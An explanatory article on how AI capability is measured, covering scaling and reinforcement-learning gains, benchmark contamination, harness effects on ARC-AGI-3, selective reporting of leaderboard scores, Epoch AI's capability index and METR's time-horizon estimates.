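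This explains how a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a score. Whether the rise is an illusion depends on how the model is used. Someone copying a 10-digit account number needs all ten digits, so a rise from 11% to 60% is a large, real gain for them. Scoring with partial credit would have shown earlier that the gain was coming.

But the arithmetic doesn't make the jump predictable from a model's overall loss, because the *p* in the formula refers to the tokens of one kind of answer, while overall loss is an average over a large body of text. A forecaster still needs to know how well the model will predict those particular answers, and that could improve suddenly too. Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes, according to later studies that Lourie and colleagues cite.

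On multiple-choice tests, lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the model must also give that answer a higher probability than every wrong one. If the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30% while that of a wrong one rises to 35%, loss on the right answer falls but the model still picks the wrong option.

The assumption of independent errors fails badly for models that reason at length. If any wrong token ruined the result, a model with *p* = 0.99 would almost never succeed after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. In practice, longer reasoning usually raises scores, partly because a model can correct its mistakes. Correcting mistakes is a separate ability that depends heavily on later training.

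### Gains from reinforcement learning and from longer answers

Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure part of this division by working out how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning making their answers better at a given length, and how much came from letting them write far more.

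Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.6 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had made 3.7 by training 3.6 further. The equal losses that Anthropic published for them a year later are consistent with this assumption. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens in the answers. 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. At 3.6 Sonnet's answer length, 3.6 Sonnet scored below that line. Ord attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to inference compute.

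| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated the split at about half and half by comparing 3.6 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off. But as they noted, 3.7 Sonnet still wrote about twice as much as 3.6 Sonnet in that setting, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length, an error that Ord's method corrects.

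Ord's figures are more useful for working out costs than for identifying causes. As Ord points out, reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Without that training, 3.6 Sonnet might have gained little from writing 30 times as much. Most of the improvement required both the training and the longer reasoning, so we can't divide it into the amount each one caused. The distinction still matters to a buyer, because a developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the extra tokens every time the model answers. On MATH level 5, a customer who could afford only short answers would have got 6 of the 34 points.

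The analysis covers one pair of models from one company, on mathematics and science questions with definite answers. Ord noted that companies could repeat it more easily with their own models, and that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important. Outsiders can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning in that comparison, because a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in other ways.

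Epoch AI's ECI scores suggest the combined effect was large. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. However, a separate Epoch AI analysis places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before those models came out.

### Whether pretraining had stalled or only paused

Ord also argued that the growth of pretraining, the main trend in AI until then, had stalled. A commenter replied that it had only paused, and that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they expected too much of it. OpenAI had used about 10 times as much compute as for GPT-4, whereas the admired step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times as much. The commenter said developers would not have the hardware for another step of that size until 2028 to 2030. The commenter also expected reinforcement learning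 to contribute far less than pretraining in the near term, and considered its rapid growth in 2025 to 2027 mostly a one-time boost.

In response, Ord separated three things that people mean when they talk about scaling:

- **The scaling law**, which relates compute to loss. Ord thought it might well still hold.
- **Growth in compute.** Leading developers had once multiplied the compute for their best models by more than 10 each year, and Ord put the current figure below 3.
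- **The practical value of each tenfold increase.** Ord thought this had fallen too, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only material such as Reddit comments left to add.

The scaling law can therefore be exactly right while pretraining contributes less each year. Ord pointed out that, by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's leading model at the time had used only about twice as much compute as the original GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. xAI had used even more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, but Ord judged its model only about the fifth best.

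The losses of OpenAI's models support Ord's account of the years up to late 2025. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over that period, Epoch AI's capability score (ECI) for OpenAI's models rose from 125.8 to 152.0. GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining still worked, but at a high price. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, about what the best ECI score gained every eight or nine months after reasoning models arrived. Raschka, who had insisted throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, takes OpenAI's graph as confirmation. The graph does confirm that pretraining could still improve, but apart from GPT-4.5 it shows little improvement in loss among the models OpenAI released before 2026.

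OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply since February 2026, which supports the commenter's view that the pause was temporary, a possibility Ord had left open. But the fall came years before the hardware the commenter was waiting for. Better methods seem to explain much of Anthropic's improvement, since most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Ord's criticism was about adding more chips and explicitly excluded such improvements, so his narrower claim could still hold. OpenAI has not published the compute behind each of its losses, so it is unclear how much of its improvement came from better methods.

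The prediction that reinforcement learning would matter much less than pretraining looks weaker given Ivanov's finding that half of the improvement in open reasoning models came at a fixed loss. That half amounts to 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). It includes every improvement outside pretraining, such as better worked examples and longer reasoning, so reinforcement learning can't account for all of it.

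There is also some evidence on whether the boost was a one-time event. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that continues into December 2026, looked at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's scores rose at a roughly constant rate before and after the change. Nostalgebraist thinks this suggests that both companies got the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later.

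If so, the boost was one-time only in the sense that each company's rate of progress rose once. After a single jump in ability, scores would have gone back to rising at the old rate, but OpenAI's kept rising at the new one. The data on Anthropic are sparse, and many people attribute its speed-up to AI agents that help with research. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so better pretraining may explain part of the more recent gains.

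## Experiments that change the test and watch the score

Scores have risen faster since companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. Two possible reasons are that models have become more capable in general and that developers have trained them on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. A rising score is consistent with both, so researchers can learn more by varying one feature of a test, such as its questions or the harness, and measuring how much the same model's score changes.

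### New questions of the same kind

A model that has learned to solve a type of problem should do equally well on new problems of the same difficulty, while one that has memorised answers should do worse. The comparison works only if the new problems are equally difficult.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems built to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from any language model, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models too old to have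 trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Among the newer models, the largest drop was about 8 points from GSM8K to the new problems. For a model scoring near 80%, that is about five standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

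The leading models of 2024 scored as well, or nearly as well, on the new problems. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, so most of its original score reflected real ability, although contamination had raised it.

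### Memorised repairs in a coding benchmark

Grade-school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models. A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. Both the bugs and their original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

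OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem. For one task, Gemini reproduced the description and the repair from the identification number alone.

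These answers show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. A second part of the study gives a better idea of that. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so many correct repairs would fail.

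Paul cites a later score of 93.9% on the benchmark. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from conventions in the surrounding code, and it may also have remembered some. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that only a later release of the software introduced. A programmer might also know about that parameter, but such knowledge would not help with a company's private code.

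OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On 20 newer vulnerabilities, from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 11.5%, or to 5.5% under a stricter limit on the number of turns.

Contamination may not explain the whole 61-point fall, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty the way Zhang and colleagues did with theirs, and OpenAI warns that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit in the required way. The fresh set is more useful for comparing the two models, since Astra had reached the ceiling of the old one.

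### Reworded questions and successor tests

Researchers can reword old problems instead of writing new ones. Rewording keeps the difficulty nearly constant, but a model that depends on the exact wording it saw in training should score lower.

Paul compared model rankings across 264,761 paraphrased questions, and they barely changed within each group of models. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. But two models that both scored 100% on the original questions differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to rewording. Neither the score nor the ranking shows that difference, which would matter to a buyer whose customers phrase requests in unpredictable ways.

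Stable rankings also don't rule out contamination, because every model might have seen the same questions. A model that has memorised the solution method, not just the wording, can pass a paraphrased test without being able to solve anything new.

Paul contrasts this stability with the drop in scores on harder successors to a benchmark. The top score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although the ranking stayed the same. Between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, it fell from 84.6% to 0.37%. Paul takes these drops as evidence that scores support claims about rankings but not about capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but each successor changed several things at once.

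*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes tasks that require substantial changes across several files. The benchmark uses code with licences that discourage companies from training on it, along with private code bought from startups. When OpenAI repeated its memory probe on the new benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model recalled a complete repair. The 16-point drop could therefore come from harder tasks, from less contamination, or from the broken tests that OpenAI later found in about 30% of the tasks.

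The change from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 was much larger. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle follows its own logic, which the solver has to discover. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The scoring changed as well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, defines the score for a completed level as the square of the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

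Under these rules, a model that finished only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.42%. The four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. They failed at nearly everything, since finishing every level at a fifth of human efficiency would have earned about 4%. But subtracting 0.37 from 84.6 doesn't measure how much ability disappeared, because the two numbers are on different scales.

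### The same model in a different harness

Six months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives a fuller account in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested Astra on games withheld from the public, using two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets long.

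| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the harness mattered more than changing the reasoning effort. Astra did much better and cost less in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

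OpenAI had already found a likely reason. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

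This also casts doubt on some earlier diagnoses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common failures, including solving a level without learning the game. That failure may have been partly due to the model, but a harness that discards reasoning makes it harder for any model to learn.

Both Astra scores are informative. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. News reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

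ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a benchmark. Astra's run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed.

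A harness can also contain human knowledge of the test. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, compares the vendor's own result for Claude Opus 5 with the model's leaderboard score of 30.16%. The vendor gave the model tools for writing and running code and tested it on 25 games, the same number as in the easier public set. ARC Prize does not accept public games as a measure of progress, so the two scores probably come from different games as well as different harnesses.

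Testing different harnesses on the same games shows how much the harness alone can affect the score. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 17 private puzzle games in which the player draws a path through a grid and must work out the hidden rules. They scored the first five levels of each game by efficiency relative to people, much as ARC-AGI-3 does.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
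|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness, board as text | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Same harness, board as raw pixel values | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Prime-Agent, which lets the model run code | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 |

Showing the board as pixel values hardly affected Opus 5's score, but Kimi K3 lost almost two-thirds of its score and fell behind Opus 4.8. Letting the models run code more than doubled Opus 5's score. Its score in Prime-Agent fell to 4.4 when the researchers counted only levels where it produced the winning moves without code, so most of its success there involved programs that searched for or generated solutions. Solving levels this way is a real ability for a user who lets the model run code, but it is weaker evidence that the model can work out rules by reasoning alone.

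Coding benchmarks have the same problem. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that results on SWE-bench, the original version of SWE-bench Verified, often depend on elaborate prompts, retries and choosing the best of several attempts. Teams also tune their harnesses on parts of the benchmark, so a harness can fit the test too closely even if the model has never seen it.

### Publishing the best of several attempts

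A developer can raise its published score by testing many variants and publishing only the best result, without changing the test or improving any model.

Suppose a company has ten equally good variants, and each one's score differs from its true value by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 above its true value, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The highest of the ten scores is therefore more than 1.5 too high about half the time, and on average it is 1.54 too high. On the 1,000-question tax exam, where the standard error was 0.95 points, the highest score among ten models with a true score of 90% would average about 91.5%.

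That calculation assumes independent noise, but variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Luck they all share doesn't raise one variant's score relative to the others. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Variants tested | Gain if independent | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
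| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |

The gains are in standard deviations of a single score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) tried to estimate a realistic correlation. In one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 for answers to individual questions but only 0.46 for overall scores, because a small benchmark contributed most of the noise. When they treated whole subjects rather than single questions as the random sample for another of the benchmarks, the correlation for overall scores rose to 0.92. An outsider who knows neither the correlation nor the number of variants can't correct a published score, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before a given lead would no longer hold up.

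Most of the leads were too small to be statistically supported, even before correcting for selection. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this was true for 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it.

The best-documented case of private testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

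To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11, so the best of ten identical and independent copies would gain about 17 points on average. This experiment is better evidence than the researchers' simulation, for which the paper gives inconsistent results: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the test of identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of it.

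Choosing among variants is a normal part of development. If the variants really differ, the one with the best score is probably better than the average variant. The error comes from publishing the score that decided the choice. A developer could avoid it by retesting the chosen variant on new questions or votes and publishing only the second result.

OpenAI's launch tables for Astra are selective in a milder way, because they give each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company also revised several figures after publishing them. According to TNW, the changes included Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and a rival model's score on a mathematics benchmark, which fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%.

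Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, gave a more innocent explanation: settings and scores often change in the last hours before a launch. Two of the revisions favoured Anthropic, so the changes alone don't prove an intention to mislead, but they show that some differences between models in the launch tables were no larger than the effect of changing the test conditions.

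### Goodhart's law and training to the test

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means the score, not the ability it is supposed to track.

A score depends partly on the ability a test is meant to measure and partly on preparation for that test. As long as nobody prepares, differences between models' scores mostly reflect ability. Once a high score attracts customers, developers have a reason to work on whichever is easier to improve. The score keeps rising but becomes weaker evidence of the ability.

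In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same budget but with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Chatbot Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change brought limited benefits on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024, when several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

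The *ARC-AGI-3* report distinguishes two degrees of training to the test. A developer who prepares a system using the public games overfits to those particular games, and one who trains a model on thousands of imitations overfits to the whole type. Keeping games private prevents only the first kind of overfitting. Training on a type of task is legitimate if users want that task done. For example, a developer who trains a model on programming exercises is improving a programming tool. Training on imitation ARC games is a problem only because ARC Prize intends the games to test how a model handles something it was not prepared for.

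### Explaining a collapse and a quick recovery

The best leaderboard score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 about 30%, and Astra 62.7% in September, without OpenAI's harness. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. These recoveries could mean that models quickly improved in general, or that developers began training them for the new tests.

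Astra's results on other tasks support general improvement. It scored 64.6% on a test of scientific computing tasks, up from its predecessor's 22.4%. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart; the previous bound was 240. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor.

Astra's efficiency in the games is weaker evidence of intelligence than it looks, because someone who has practised on thousands of similar games will also need few moves to learn another. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gets within a game, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes what the model learned beforehand. OpenAI says its harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover the training data.

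A better check is a different test of the same ability that developers had no chance to prepare for. The *Witness* games come close. They seem to test the discovery of rules, since Opus 5 scored 97.8 on the practice games when it was told the rules and 63.6 when it received general advice of the same length. On the first five levels of the private games, Astra scored 27.6 and Opus 5 scored 30.6, and each solved just under a quarter of all levels. If Astra had become much better at discovering rules in general, it should have beaten Opus 5 clearly on these games, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

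This is evidence that part of Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 is specific to that style of game, but it isn't conclusive. Astra completed 10 of its 85 attempts at a whole game, while Opus 5 completed 2. The *Witness* harness relies on notes that the models write for themselves, which may put Astra at a disadvantage, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did.

Both explanations can be true at once. Ning and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 games with different rules from those in the private test. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of related skills, such as deciphering codes and designing experiments. Training on one type of puzzle therefore improved wider skills a little. An even smaller model gained nothing from the same training.

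The most direct way to test whether preparation explains Astra's lead over Opus 5 would be to give both models the same practice games. If Opus 5 then caught up, the lead would have come largely from preparation. Outsiders can't retrain the leading companies' private models, but they can write new tests and keep them secret until a model is finished. The first score on such a test, before any developer can respond to it, is the best available evidence of general improvement.

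For SWE-bench Pro, even a perfect comparison of training data would not fully explain the recovery. The best model scored 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. Either their tests accepted incomplete work, or the model guessed or remembered requirements missing from the instructions. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after its audit.

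## Composite indices and time horizons

Benchmarks saturate, so tracking AI over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual tests. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose by statistically linking many benchmarks. METR uses a familiar unit, time, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The index relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sat different exams. The theory explains each score by the model's ability, θ, and two properties of the test: its difficulty, *b*, and its discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of success is:

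P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, and it takes two tests that both have *a* = 1.

| | Score at ability 2 | Score at ability 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of difficulty 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
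| Test of difficulty 3 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |

The model improved by one unit of ability in both rows, but its score rose by about three times as many percentage points on the harder test. The odds, or the number of successes per failure, grew by a factor of 2.7 on both tests, from 7.4 to 20.1 on the easy one and from 0.37 to 1 on the hard one. The index can therefore count a small gain near the ceiling of an old benchmark as equal to a large gain in the middle of a new one. If the harder test had *a* = 2, the score would have risen more steeply, from 12% to 50%.

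Epoch AI can't observe ability, difficulty or discrimination directly, so it estimates them from a large table of scores with many empty cells. Its software adjusts the estimates until the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. Models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks make comparisons across years possible. If an old benchmark puts model B one unit above model A, and a new one puts model C 1.5 units above B, then C is 2.5 units above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. Errors in B's results could distort this comparison.

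The formula also needs adjusting for tests on which guessing earns marks or a perfect score is impossible. For an index based on a single benchmark, Epoch AI subtracted the score expected from guessing, then divided by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing score. If guessing earns 25% and the highest achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%.

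The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is why neither model has an error range. Equal steps on the ECI are equal changes in log-odds under the assumed curve, but they may not be equal steps in anything a user cares about. Lewis raised the same difficulty about benchmark scores in general.

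### What one number hides

In Epoch AI's breakdown by field, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and 164 on software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 on software. Astra has the higher overall score, but someone choosing a programming assistant by the software score would pick Fable 5.1.

The formula represents each model's ability with a single number. If a model is better at programming than at everything else, the formula treats the difference as error, and the overall score is a compromise that depends on which benchmarks are in the table. If the table had included more programming tests, Fable 5.1 might have come out ahead.

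Gaps of two or three points are also small compared with the uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, which predate Astra, the top four models scored between 161.1 and 162.5, each with a 90% range of roughly six points. Old models' scores also change when the data are updated. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in an earlier version to 153.1 in September, although the model had not changed.

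Other composites hide differences in the same way. Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the broad index from Artificial Analysis, but its results on individual tests had changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly, fell from 92% to 51%. Its score on automating business workflows rose from 60% to 69%, while the quality of its presentations got worse. A customer might care a great deal about any of these changes, which the overall score doesn't show.

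Forecasts of the ECI do have a good record. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before Astra came out, passes between 165 and 166 in early September, and Astra scored 166. By November, two newer models led the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### How METR measures a time horizon

Hours of human work are easier to interpret than index points. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a measure in these units, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to complete it, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it in four steps.

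1. **Collect tasks.** The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded.
2. **Time people on them.** METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no usable times, it generally relies on an expert's estimate.
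3. **Run the model.** The model makes several attempts at each task, typically six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length, then reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is:

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as the ECI formula, with ln *t* as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long people take, whereas Epoch AI infers it from models' scores. METR also fits a slope for each model instead of each test.

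### Half the time and most of the time

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. To find the horizon for a higher success rate *p*, METR rearranges the formula:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the expression in brackets is 1/4. With a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.86, the 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 24 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

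| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

With a steeper slope of 2, a model with the same 50% horizon of 2 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The gap between the two horizons therefore shows how gradually a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The example is close to a real case. In August 2025, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a running series of comments on LessWrong. The gap was wider for public models in early 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 12 hours and 1.5 hours.

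A 50% success rate can also be an average of tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who could tell in advance which tasks were in the reliable third would find the model much more useful than the 50% rate suggests.

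METR does not publish a 99% horizon. The slope in the example would put it at about 34 seconds, but an estimate this extreme depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The time horizon doesn't measure how long a model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

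### The doubling time

The original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added tasks, fixed or removed faulty ones, and remeasured 14 models.

| | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those long tasks timed on people | 6 | 5 |
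| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run trend did not change, partly because METR reused the old measurements for models released before 2023, but the recent trend became steeper. Forecasts depend heavily on which row of the table they use, since a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, 131 days by about 7, and 89 days by about 17.

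When METR revised its tasks, its time horizon estimates for the same models changed. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Earlier that month, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, had used Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as its example, which the revision raised to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

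METR published a larger update on November 20, with tasks that take people much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also introduced METR's own composite index. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold in a year.

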